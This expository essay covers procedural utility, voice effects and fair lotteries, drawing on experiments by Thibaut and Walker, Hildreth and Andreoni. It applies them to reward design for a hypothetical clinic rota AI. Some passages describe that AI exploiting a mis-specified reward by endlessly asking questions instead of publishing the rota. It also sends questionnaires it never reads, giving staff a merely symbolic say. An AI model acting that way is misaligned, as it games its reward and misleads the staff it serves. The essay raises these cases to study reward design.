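# How much people value the way outcomes are reached, and what that means for reward design

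## What it means to value a procedure for its own sake

A process preference is a preference about how an outcome comes about when the outcome itself is held fixed. For example, suppose a clinic uses an AI system to write its holiday rota. The system has every past rota and swap on file, and it predicts requests well. It can publish the rota at once, or it can first ask each doctor, nurse and receptionist which days matter to them. Even if both routes lead to the same rota, some of the staff may prefer to be asked. Comparing the rotas can't reveal this preference, because they are identical.

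Economists long left preferences about procedures out of their models, but psychologists have studied them in courts and workplaces since the 1970s. These preferences matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because alignment relies mostly on data about outcomes. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the dominant approach as turning people's preferences into data points about the outcomes they prefer.

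The clinic's staff could have three reasons for wanting the system to ask. Asking may improve the rota, for example by revealing that a nurse's sister has moved her wedding to 27 December, which no file records. This is the procedure's instrumental value. Asking also shows staff how the clinic regards them. If the system consults the doctors but skips a receptionist, the receptionist learns something about the standing of receptionists, even if the system grants every day they requested. Finally, some staff may simply want a say, regardless of what it leads to or signals. This is the procedure's intrinsic value.

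Workplace psychologists have sorted the motives in a similar way. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, review three models of why workers care about fair treatment. In the instrumental model, which goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's research on disputes, people accept a bad result now because they expect fair procedures to benefit them in the long run. In Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's relational model, people value fair treatment as a sign that the group counts them as full members. Several studies, on subjects from layoffs to water conservation, support the relational model for people who identify strongly with the group and the instrumental model for those who do not.

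Robert Folger objected that both models rest on self-interest, whether in material gain or in standing. His alternative, which Cropanzano and colleagues call the moral virtues model, is based on respect for human dignity and on the observation that people care about justice for strangers even when they gain nothing themselves. This model comes closest to describing intrinsic value, but only roughly, because a doctor who protests when the system leaves out the cleaners is defending a principle and may not personally want to answer questions about the rota.

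Thibaut and Walker's long view also makes intrinsic value harder to isolate. Even when this year's rota is fixed, staff still have an instrumental reason to value being asked if they expect the habit to protect them next year. A test of intrinsic value therefore has to hold those expectations fixed as well.

### Procedural utility

Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) begin *Introducing Procedural Utility* with a puzzle similar to the clinic's. University faculty are often unhappy with a decision when nobody properly consulted them on it, even if they agree with it completely. The economists explain this by procedural utility, the well-being people get from a procedure itself, apart from its results. They build the concept from three parts.

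Utility here means well-being, which covers pleasure and pain, mood, and satisfaction with life. This revives an older sense of the word. Since the 1930s, economists have mostly inferred utility from people's choices instead of trying to observe it directly.

Second, this well-being comes from the processes and institutions themselves. People get utility from living under them, in addition to the utility they get from the income or goods these deliver.

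The third part is the causal claim that procedures give people information that affects their sense of self. Frey and colleagues draw on the self-determination theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan to name three needs that a procedure can serve or frustrate. Autonomy is the experience of organising one's own actions and causing things to happen. Relatedness is connection to others, including being treated as a respected member of a group. Competence is the sense of being capable and effective in one's surroundings. Asking a nurse about Christmas shifts could serve all three needs, since it lets the nurse influence the rota, shows that the nurse's wishes count, and treats the nurse as someone who knows how the ward runs.

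This definition of procedural utility includes both the informative and intrinsic reasons for wanting a say, and excludes only the instrumental one. It is narrower than process preference in one respect, since the doctor who speaks up for the cleaners has a process preference but may feel no better when it is satisfied. In *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, Benz (2005) also distinguishes procedural utility from concern for fair outcomes, such as an even spread of Christmas shifts, and from concern for the intentions behind an act.

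### The objection that a procedure is just another outcome

An economist may object that this idea adds nothing new, because if staff value having a say, then a say is one of the outcomes they get, like days off. Frey and colleagues agree that procedures count as outcomes if an outcome is defined as whatever people value. But they reply that in the models economists actually build, outcomes are instrumental and often monetary, so the analysis leaves out procedures that affect well-being directly. They compare the idea that people value procedures for their own sake with the concept of transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals. These were ordinary costs before anyone named them, but naming them helped economists explain things they had missed.

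A more serious worry than the verbal one is that the concept predicts nothing if a researcher can attribute any puzzling choice to a taste for the procedure. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, admit that the idea is open to this charge. They add that standard economics often runs the same risk when it assumes that every change in behaviour reflects a change in costs or prices. They propose specifying the conditions under which procedural utility should show up. Frey and colleagues predict, for example, that people care more about procedures when it is hard to leave. Staff at the only clinic in a valley should then mind a silent rota more than agency nurses who can take shifts elsewhere. This prediction could turn out to be false, so the concept is testable.

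Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also covers the process that produced it, including who made the choice. Sen's example is a garden party with one very comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted to sit there if the host insists, yet decline to take the chair when free to choose. The culmination outcome is the same whether the host seats the guest there or the guest takes the chair, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because a different person made the choice.

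The guest seems inconsistent only to an observer who records who sits where but not the process that led to it. Sen concludes that a suitably formulated theory of maximising behaviour can accommodate such concerns, though the regularities that standard models assume need significant modification. So the objector is right that the description of an outcome can include the procedure, but someone has to add it, and a record of finished rotas leaves it out.

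### A simple model and three ways to measure it

The simplest way to write this down is a sum. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a person places on rota *x*, and let *d* be what the procedure adds. Then

total value = *u*(*x*) + *d*

If being consulted about a rota is worth 1 to a nurse, the nurse will take a rota worth 9.5 with consultation over one worth 10 without it. Frey and colleagues similarly argue that workers who value a procedure for its own sake should be willing to accept somewhat lower pay to work for an employer that uses it.

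The component *d* can be negative. Frey and Stutzer note that procedures lower utility when they are mentally demanding or force people to decide. For example, a junior nurse may much prefer never to be asked whether a colleague should have to work at Christmas.

A sum also assumes that *d* stays the same whatever the rota, but the psychology is more complicated. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed studies of people's reactions to decisions, on the view that outcomes and procedures interact. People generally mind an unfair procedure more when the result is bad. But a fair procedure also makes a poor result harder to accept, because it leaves people with only themselves to blame. In at least one setting, pay, the two effects seem to cancel. Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, used a large survey of British workers to show that satisfaction with pay depends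 on how the employer sets it as well as on the amount. According to Frey and colleagues, involvement in pay questions raised satisfaction equally among high and low earners. The sum is therefore only a reasonable first approximation.

Researchers estimate *d* in three main ways, each of which measures something different. The first is to ask people to rate how fair or acceptable they find a procedure. This is cheap and direct, but respondents give up nothing by answering, and Frey and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently when they face the situation in real life.

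Well-being surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives or jobs. The answers are informative, since people who report being happy smile more in company, and their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. But the researcher still has to separate the value of the procedure, *d*, from the value of the outcome, *u*(*x*). Frey and Stutzer tried this with more than 6,000 interviews in Switzerland, where the cantons differ in how far citizens can launch initiatives and referendums. Foreign residents live with the resulting policies but cannot vote, so any extra gain among citizens should reflect the right to take part. Frey and colleagues estimated that the gain in life satisfaction associated with more direct democracy was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners. The inference assumes that cantons with more direct democracy do not also treat citizens better relative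 to foreigners, which Frey and Stutzer present as a limit of their strategy.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to have something, and it is negative when the person would pay to avoid it. It captures choice at a price. The person may still be paying for better expected results, so the experimenter has to shut that motive out. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, went to some length to do so. In their experiment a proposer chose between an even split of 200 units and a split giving the proposer 20 and the other player, the responder, 180. The rules came in three versions:

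- In the dictator game the proposal took effect whatever the responder said.
- In the yes-no game the responder accepted or refused without seeing the proposal, and refusal left both with nothing.
- In the ultimatum game the responder saw the proposal first and could then refuse it, with the same penalty.

Each subject compared the ultimatum game with one of the other two. The experimenters recorded what subjects did in each game and what they expected the other player to do. Some subjects acted identically in both games and were sure that their opponent would too, so they expected the same money from both. They were still willing to pay to play one game rather than the other.

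Chlaß and colleagues suggest what *d* might contain here. They count each player's strategies and subtract a penalty for inequality, which is larger for the player with fewer strategies. The proposer always has two. The responder has one in the dictator game, two in the yes-no game and four in the ultimatum game, where a strategy specifies a yes or no to each of two possible proposals. Only the yes-no game gives both players the same number. The experiment was not designed to test this formula, and choices also varied with how simple and efficient subjects found each game, so *d* seems to combine several concerns even in a simple laboratory task.

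The three measures can give different results. A nurse could rate consultation as very fair, report the same job satisfaction with or without it, and refuse to give up an hour's pay for it.

### The vocabulary of reward

Designers who want a machine to take *d* into account usually use the framework of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward. At each step the system is in a state, which for the rota means the requests on file and the shifts already filled. It then takes an action, such as sending a question or publishing the rota. A policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and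 1 for every step of delay. Because staff may answer in different ways, one policy can produce many trajectories, and its expected return is the average of their returns, weighted by probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

Suppose publishing a good rota gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Publishing at once returns 10. Asking first and publishing one step later returns 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. A system with this reward function has a slight reason to skip the question, even though the rota is the same. If the designer adds a reward *d* for asking, then asking first returns *d* + 9.5, and the system asks whenever *d* exceeds 0.5. The reward *d* is a process term, the part of a reward function that depends on how an outcome was reached. Researchers disagree about whether rewards can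 express every goal, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the belief that they can among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

A process term is only right if the staff value asking for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of how badly things can go wrong when a reward treats a means as an end. A system passes through an intermediate state that carries a penalty to reach a goal with a large reward, then has to wait a long time before it can try again. The designer mistakenly rewards the intermediate state, at a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, the best policy under the faulty reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy available under the true reward.

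Their theorem covers only this small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the goal comes up rarely and the means is always available. The clinic is such a case, because a holiday rota comes out a few times a year and a system can send questionnaires every day. If staff want consultation only because it improves the rota, a system rewarded for each question may keep asking and delay publishing. If they want consultation for its own sake but the designer treats it as only a means, the system will stop asking as soon as its predictions are good enough.

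## Being heard before a decision is made

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on which ways of settling disputes people find acceptable. They distinguished two kinds of control that a procedure can give the people it affects. Process control is influence over what the decision-maker hears, for example through a right to present evidence. Decision control is power over the result. Staff at the clinic have process control if they can tell the AI system which days matter to them, and decision control if the rota needs their consent. Voice, a chance to state one's views to whoever decides, gives people process control but no decision control.

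Many of the experiments were mock trials. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* in 1977, describe one in which students were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some students to believe they were guilty, led others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest unsure. The trial followed either an adversary procedure, in which a lawyer for each side presents the evidence, or an inquisitorial one, in which the court gathers it. Both the accused and the onlookers preferred the adversary trial.

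Thibaut and Walker then tested three features of the adversary trial separately: it has two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer works for the client instead of the court, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature raised satisfaction by the same amount among participants, whose case it was, whereas observers responded only to the presence of two lawyers.

People can want process control without wanting decision control. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, gave 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg an assault case and twelve ways of settling it, from a judge who investigates everything to plain bargaining. The Chapel Hill students generally wanted a third party to decide, while the Hamburg students did not and liked mediation best. Both groups preferred procedures with more opportunity to present evidence, though the scale tracked the opportunities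 of the side with the stronger case, which LaTour and colleagues attributed to how lopsided the case was. Similarly, in the experiment reported in *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness Judgments*, 119 undergraduates judged a hearing fairer when they could influence its content, whether or not the decision was binding.

Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that Thibaut and Walker assigned disputes about facts to a neutral investigator, because the aim there is truth. When people compete over who gets what, the aim is justice, so they thought the parties should control the evidence and present their own cases. A holiday rota is mostly a conflict of this second kind, because no investigation can establish who ought to have Christmas off.

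Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments could show which country has the better courts. College students may be less willing than other adults to hand power to a third party. The laboratory versions also exaggerated the contrast, since European courts have opposing lawyers too, and their judges have less control than one who alone asks the questions and decides when to stop. This objection matters less for the narrower finding that people want a chance to put their case, which doesn't depend on the laboratory procedures resembling any real court.

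### Influence or standing

Having a say makes people judge a procedure fairer, which later researchers call the voice effect. Judging the procedure fair in turn makes them accept the decision more readily (the fair process effect). Psychologists still disagree about what causes the voice effect.

The main competing explanations of voice are the two models from the previous section. Voice is a means of influence in Thibaut and Walker's instrumental model and a sign of standing in Lind and Tyler's relational model, which grew out of their 1988 group-value theory.

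The explanations make different predictions. If people value voice only as a means of influence, it should be worthless to them once the decision is final, and they should usually prefer a long hearing to a short one. If they value it as a sign of standing, even a brief or late hearing may be worth something, and being refused a hearing that others get should hurt. In the simple sum from the previous section, the benefit of influence is part of *u*(*x*), the expected value of the rota, and the benefit of standing is part of *d*, the value of the procedure.

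People may value being heard both because it could influence the decision and because it makes them feel respected, so the question is partly how much each reason contributes. The two reasons could also be linked. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) raises the possibility that people feel respected because their voice seems likely to get them something.

### Speaking after the decision

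Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, used timing to distinguish between the explanations. Their 179 student subjects worked towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students had no say in the goal, some could give their views only after the experimenter had settled it, and the rest gave their views beforehand. On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the mean rating was 2.43 with no voice, 3.15 with voice after the decision and 3.70 with voice before it.

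The obvious reading of these numbers splits the total effect of 1.27 into two steps. The rise of 0.72 from no voice to late voice can't reflect any influence, because the goal was already final. The further rise of 0.55 comes from the chance of influence. On this reading, 57 per cent of the total effect has nothing to do with getting a better result.

Neither step isolates a single effect. Speaking early also lowered the goal, so the 0.55 includes whatever students felt on seeing their views succeed, as well as the value of having had the chance to influence the decision. The 0.72 may include some hope of influence, since Hildreth and colleagues cite research in which people who spoke after a decision often still thought their words might affect what they got. Conversely, part of the 0.55 may reflect standing, because asking people before a decision may show them more respect than asking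 afterwards.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley also used a mediation analysis to test whether voice affected fairness ratings by way of a sense of control. They had asked the students how much control they felt they had over the goal. The type of voice explained 19% of the variance in fairness ratings, but only 3% once perceived control was accounted for. About five-sixths of the effect therefore overlaps with perceived control, which seems to favour Thibaut and Walker's explanation.

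But a student might feel some control simply because somebody listened, without expecting a better result. The students also supplied both sets of ratings, and anyone who felt well treated may have marked both high. Adjusting for perceived control could then also remove some of the value of respect. The experiment is therefore compatible with a non-instrumental share of about a sixth, based on the mediation analysis, or more than half, based on the timing. It does give good evidence that the share is above zero, since late voice raised fairness ratings by more than half a point.

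### A prize that only half can win

Hildreth and colleagues noticed that researchers had argued for decades about whether voice raises people's hopes, but had not directly asked people before the result what they expected to get. They suspected that voice would raise everyone's hopes, even when not everyone could win. People often forget that what helps them also helps their rivals. In an earlier study by other psychologists, students estimated that they had a 70 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on television comedies and a 6 per cent chance in one on the native plants of the Amazon.

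In the first experiment, 129 undergraduates had five minutes to think of uses for a cardboard box. The more creative half would win $5 each. The experimenter then announced that participants normally explain why their ideas deserve a high score. One group wrote such an explanation. The experimenter told the other group that there was no time for this that day, and they wrote about their home towns instead.

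The students with voice expected to do better. On a combined measure of six questions, they scored 0.21 and the students without voice scored −0.30, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Half of the students in each session would win regardless of what anyone wrote, so voice could not have improved everyone's chances. The students with voice also rated the procedure as fairer, giving it 6.88 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.48 from the others.

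Voice raised students' expectations of winning, as Thibaut and Walker had assumed. Hildreth and colleagues tested whether these higher expectations made the procedure seem fairer. They used a bootstrap analysis, which recomputes an estimate on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how far it could be due to chance. The part of voice's effect that came through expectations was indistinguishable from zero, both in this experiment and in a second one with 355 participants. Hildreth and colleagues write in their abstract that expectations account for "only part" of the effect of voice, but these tests did not show that they reliably account for any of it. The correlations help explain this result, since students who expected to win rated the procedure hardly any fairer than students who expected to lose.

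Five dollars is a small prize, and people's hopes might affect their judgements of fairness more when a family Christmas is at stake. Hildreth and colleagues cite field studies in which people still react strongly to fairness when the outcome is their pay, but leave the question open.

### Refused a say, or never offered one

Measuring the effect of voice requires a group without it, and experimenters can create that group in more than one way. In the first experiment, the students without voice learned that others normally got a say. The second experiment added a group that wrote about their home towns and never heard that having a say was possible. This group differed from the one refused a say mainly in how valued its members felt, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether the experimenter cared about their well-being.

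| Mean rating before the result (Hildreth and colleagues) | Had voice | Voice never mentioned | Voice refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 8) | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| Feeling valued (1 to 8) | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
| Expectation of winning (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Feeling valued accounted for part of the fairness effect when people with voice were compared with people who had been refused it, but not when they were compared with people who had never heard of it. About two-thirds of the gap in feeling valued lies between the never-mentioned and refused groups. The group-value theory may therefore better explain why refusing people a voice seems unfair than why giving them one seems fair. Neither hope nor feeling valued explained why people with voice rated the procedure as fairer than people who knew nothing about voice did. The support for feeling valued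 also needs some caution, because a question about whether the experimenter cares is close in meaning to one about fair treatment, and the two ratings correlated at .67.

How people react to not being consulted may depend on what they are used to. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that where people expect a say, not being asked will affect them much as an open refusal would. If the clinic's manager used to ask staff about the rota every October, a system that publishes it without asking takes away a say they had. Staff at a new clinic might not object. If the system consults the doctors but not the receptionists, the receptionists are in the same position as people who were openly refused a say, as soon as they find out.

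Earlier research found that people who lack information about a procedure tend to judge its fairness by the outcome. Staff who don't know how the system reached its rota may then judge the method's fairness by whether they got the days they wanted.

Having the chance to speak seems to matter more to people than using it. Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, varied this chance among 100 undergraduates and recorded whether they took it. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they found the procedure, but speaking did not. A nurse who leaves the system's questionnaire blank may still be glad to have received it. Avery's result fits the group-value theory, though an unused opportunity can also have instrumental value, because people could use it if they needed to.

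### Paying the person who listened

In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska looked at what people do with money after a hearing, rather than at ratings, which people can give without losing any money. In each three-person laboratory group, two members earned a joint sum of 2,000 units, worth €10, by counting zeros on a screen. One counted twelve screens at a high rate per screen and produced 1,800 units, and the other counted four and produced 200. The third member, the decider, then divided the sum between them "in a fair way". The decider received a flat €5 and had no stake in the division.

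In the baseline, the main earner sent the decider no message. In a second version, the earner could first send a number showing what split would be fair, and in a third, the earner could also add a written message. Afterwards the earner unexpectedly received another 1,000 units and could give any part of them to the decider. The earner did not yet know the decision, so the experimenters asked how much the earner would give for each of the 21 possible splits.

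The average gift was 103 units without voice, 210 with the figure alone and 181 with the figure and a message. Voice therefore brought the decider an extra 39 to 54 cents, from an endowment of €5. Gifts did not differ reliably between the two voice versions, so adding a message to the figure had no clear further effect. Gifts were higher with voice even for most splits that left the earner with less than half. The difference was too small to be reliable when the earner got less than about a quarter or, in the version with a message, about four-fifths or more, but average gifts were never lower with voice.

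Kleine and colleagues checked whether voice simply puts people in a generous mood by repeating the baseline and the figure-only version with a charity as the recipient. The average gifts, 184 and 197 units, did not differ significantly, so the extra money in the main experiment was apparently meant for the person who had listened.

Earners with voice felt they had more influence but did not expect more money. They expected about 1,230 units, compared with 1,334 in the baseline. Hildreth and colleagues, by contrast, found that voice raised hopes, and the different tasks may explain why. A contestant who writes about why their own ideas are the best has reason to become more hopeful, while an earner who has to name a fair split must think about the other worker's claim. The earners were right not to expect more, because the deciders gave them less when they had spoken. Their total earnings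 were about 1,870 to 1,890 units with voice and 2,144 without it. The earners did not know this when they chose their gifts.

Women and men also responded very differently to voice, which the average obscures and Kleine and colleagues had not predicted. Women gave 107 units without voice and 282 or 232 in the two versions with it, while men gave between 100 and 107 throughout. The three versions had only 88 earners in total, and workplace surveys disagree on whether women respond more to fair procedures, so the difference needs a larger test. If it held up, a single value of *d* for the whole clinic would be wrong for almost everyone there.

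A gift to the decider measures gratitude, which differs from willingness to pay for voice. These earners got voice for free and then chose how to treat the person who had granted it.

### When speaking changes nothing

Giving people a voice can also make them less willing to accept an outcome. In *How does voice matter?*, Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin (2012) used the ultimatum game, in which a responder can refuse a proposer's offer. They let responders state their views before seeing the offer. As Kleine and colleagues summarise the results, responders who wrote to the experimenter, who had no part in the offer, became willing to accept less, while those who wrote to the proposer demanded more.

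Ong and colleagues conclude that people like to express their views and are disappointed when doing so makes no difference to their outcomes. They found strong effects from both, but none from a sense that the procedure was fair. People seem to value expressing their views for its own sake, but when the listener has power over the result, they also expect to influence it, and their disappointment if they don't can outweigh the benefit of having spoken.

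Brice Corgnet and Roberto Hernán-González found a similar pattern in their 2013 article *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*. In their experiment, letting subjects make a suggestion made them kinder to a decider who followed it and harsher to one who did not.

The earners in the experiment by Kleine and colleagues showed no such resentment, most likely because their decider had nothing to gain. A proposer who reads a request and then makes a low offer has put self-interest first, whereas an impartial judge who decides against someone may just have seen the case differently. The clinic's AI system has no holidays at stake, but if the staff see it as management's tool for saving on overtime, they may treat it more like a proposer than a judge.

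People who have had a say sometimes resent a bad outcome more than they would have if nobody had asked them, which psychologists call the frustration effect. The idea dates to Robert Folger's work in 1977 and applies especially where voice fails repeatedly. One refusal is compatible with a fair hearing, but by the third, the person has some evidence that nobody was listening. Both explanations of the voice effect then predict resentment, because voice has brought no influence and no longer signals respect.

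We can learn little about this case from the experiments with money, because they ran only once and the earners who stayed generous after a poor split were answering in advance about a split they had not yet seen. A nurse who has asked for Christmas off three years running and worked it every time is in a different position. Hildreth and colleagues warn, based on their results, that organisations may be tempted to offer a purely symbolic say because it takes little effort and makes people feel fairly treated. But if a say also raises hopes, it is a poor way to pacify people whose demands the organisation does not intend to meet. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. An AI system that can send a thousand courteous questionnaires without reading the replies makes a symbolic say even easier to offer, and so more tempting.

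## Fair ways of dividing things: lotteries, queues, prices and merit

After hearing everyone, a decision-maker still has to settle who gets what. Suppose the clinic's AI system asks about the holidays and learns that two nurses want Christmas Day off, but the ward can spare only one. They have worked there equally long, and both have small children. The system could pick one or toss a coin. One nurse gets the day off either way, but most people would probably find the coin toss fairer.

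### One treat and two children

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, described a mother with two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat she can't split. She is happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose between them herself. The economist Peter Diamond had raised the same problem in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi, who held that a society should rank its options by expected utility.

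The mother's preference sounds reasonable, but it contradicts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. On this theory, a gamble is worth the average of what its possible results are worth, weighted by their probabilities. Let *U*(*A*) be the value the mother places on Abby getting the treat, and *U*(*B*) the value she places on Ben getting it. Then

value of the toss = ½*U*(*A*) + ½*U*(*B*)

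½*U*(*A*) + ½*U*(*B*) ≤ the larger of *U*(*A*) and *U*(*B*)

The value of the toss is an average of the values of the two alternatives, so it can't be higher than both. If the mother doesn't mind which child gets the treat, she shouldn't mind whether she tosses a coin for it.

The mother breaks the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if a person finds two options equally good, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions should leave them equally good. The mother finds "Abby gets it" and "Ben gets it" equally good. Mixing each half and half with "Ben gets it" turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second unchanged, so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to Ben.

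Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) explain in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that the value of a coin toss depends on whether fairness is judged by people's chances or by their results. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and 0 to the other, and that the mother multiplies the two figures, a simple way to favour equality. If she multiplies what each child can expect, the toss scores ½ × ½, or ¼, while giving the treat to Abby scores 1 × 0, or 0. If she multiplies what each child ends up with, every result scores 0, and so does the toss. She therefore prefers the toss if she cares about equal chances, but has no use for it if she cares only about equal results, because one child goes without in any case. An AI system that maximises an expected reward defined only over finished rotas has no use for a toss either.

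Mothers who care about equal results may be rare. Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani studied how real parents divide resources between their children and found no evidence that the parents cared about equalising outcomes.

The usual defence of the mother is that *U*(*A*) and *U*(*B*) leave something out. Abby getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abby getting it because her mother picked her. This is the same move as Sen's comprehensive outcome, which includes the process. If a fair toss adds *d* to whatever follows, then

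value of the toss = ½*U*(*A*) + ½*U*(*B*) + *d*

The toss is now better than both alternatives whenever *d* is more than half the difference between *U*(*A*) and *U*(*B*). Even a mother who slightly favours one child may therefore toss the coin without violating the theory. The extra value comes from the children's claims, since someone choosing between two identical apples has no reason to toss a coin.

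The new description also explains what happens next in Machina's story. Abby wins, and Ben argues that his mother should toss again because she preferred a toss to simply giving Abby the treat. In the retelling by Andreoni and colleagues, his mother replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance." She isn't contradicting herself if the history counts, because Abby won the treat fairly and a second toss would add nothing.

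This defence, like procedural utility in general, needs a prediction that could be false. The natural one is that people who value a fair draw will accept its result.

### Accepting a lottery

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, tested whether people accept a fair lottery in place of an equal division. They used a sequential "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players both gain from agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. One player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. In some versions the proposer could offer an even-handed division, and in others an unbiased lottery. According to the working-paper version, the patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar. Players seem to have treated the lottery as roughly as good as an equal division, provided it was unbiased, even though it left one of them with less.

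In ultimatum games, people also accept a small share more readily from a random device than from a person who chose it. This may be partly because a low offer from a person is an insult as well as a loss, rather than because people like lotteries. A random device has no intentions to resent. If the clinic's manager always gives Christmas off to a friend, tossing a coin would be an improvement partly because the manager would no longer decide.

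Even a tiny chance of getting the better role can affect what people offer and accept. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) had people play 20 rounds of the ultimatum game and varied each player's chance of becoming the proposer, usually the better role. When the weaker player had a 1 per cent chance instead of none, proposers offered significantly less and responders accepted more often. Such a chance is worth very little money. If proposing earned a player an extra $10, a 1 per cent chance of proposing would be worth ten cents.

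However, people also respond to how equal the chances are, not only to whether they have one. In *Everyone Wants a Chance* (Grimalda, Kar and Proto, 2012), people accepted a given offer less often as the chances became more unequal. The result for the 1 per cent chance is still a little worrying, since it means that a nearly worthless chance can help persuade someone to accept a worse deal.

### Before the draw and after it

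Andreoni and colleagues tested whether 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, would stand by a fair draw. In each task, a draw from 20 lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. The computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the student divided the other ten. If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, a student who wanted equal chances would give two to A and eight to B.

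Students who decided before the draw mostly evened out the totals in this way. Others divided their tickets only after learning that one of these tickets would win, which made the computer's tickets worthless. Most often, they gave each family five tickets. They evened out the totals 34 percentage points less often than the students who decided beforehand, and chose five-five splits 35 points more often.

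Both groups could be said to equalise whatever chances remained. The harder case was when students who had decided before the draw learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs and were unexpectedly allowed to revise their choices. In the main version of this test, they revised 68.3 per cent of their choices, and 71.1 per cent of those revisions were to an even split.

These revisions change the odds. Suppose family A holds all ten of the computer's tickets, and the student gives the other ten to family B. Each family has a 50 per cent chance. If the student will split those ten evenly whenever they include the winner, family A's overall chance is

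½ + ½ × ½ = ¾

Family A had its chance with the computer's tickets and lost, and the student gave it another. Machina's mother would have refused.

One explanation is that the students wanted equal odds overall but gave in to a different idea of fairness once the draw had begun. People who know this about themselves should welcome a rule that prevents them from revising. Alternatively, the students may have believed all along that each decision has to be fair when they make it, whatever this does to the overall odds. In that case they should want to keep the option to revise.

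Andreoni and colleagues let students choose between binding themselves to their answers and staying free to revise them. About 40 per cent strictly preferred to bind themselves and about 30 per cent strictly preferred to stay flexible. This is weak support for the charge of inconsistency, because the students who bound themselves were mostly those least likely to revise, and many may just have wanted to avoid entering their answers twice. Students who tended to revise were more likely to want flexibility.

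In another test, students had to decide in advance what should happen if their ticket won. Many evened out the totals and, in the same plan, ordered an even split for later, so they can't have been giving in to a temptation they hadn't foreseen. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours a consistent belief in fairness at each moment, though they allow that students may also have wanted to avoid responsibility for picking the winner.

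This counts against the simple defence of Machina's mother, in which a fair draw adds a fixed *d* and settles what is fair. For many of these students, what was fair depended on how much of the draw had already taken place. If a clinic draws for its holidays in stages, staff will probably ask for the odds to be evened up again after each stage.

### Prices, queues and shortages

The claimants in these experiments are equal by design, which is rarely true outside the laboratory. A lottery is also only one of several ways to ration something scarce, and Frey and colleagues review surveys that asked people to judge the alternatives. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 per cent of respondents called this unfair.

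Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne later asked people about a similar price rise and other ways of dealing with a shortage. This time 73 per cent called the price rise unfair, while 57 per cent said the same of allocation by the local authorities and 24 per cent of first come, first served. People considered a lottery the least fair, with only 14 per cent calling it fair.

This seems odd given the laboratory results. The likely reason is that people who want a shovel differ in ways that seem to matter. One may have an elderly neighbour to dig out, and another may have got up at six to be first at the door. A lottery ignores these differences, while a queue at least rewards the person who got up early.

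Lotteries do better when nobody has a special claim. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues asked 900 people how a society should choose the site for a noxious facility. Of these, 79 per cent accepted negotiation, 39 per cent a referendum and 32 per cent a lottery. Only 20 per cent accepted paying people to take the facility, and 4 per cent accepted making people pay to avoid it. The lottery may have ranked above both price systems because everyone has much the same claim to be spared.

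Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found that support for a site fell when its neighbours were offered compensation. Frey and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the money as a bribe. They suggest compensation that addresses people's specific worries, such as better medical facilities for those who fear for their health, although this is less efficient than cash by the standards of conventional economics.

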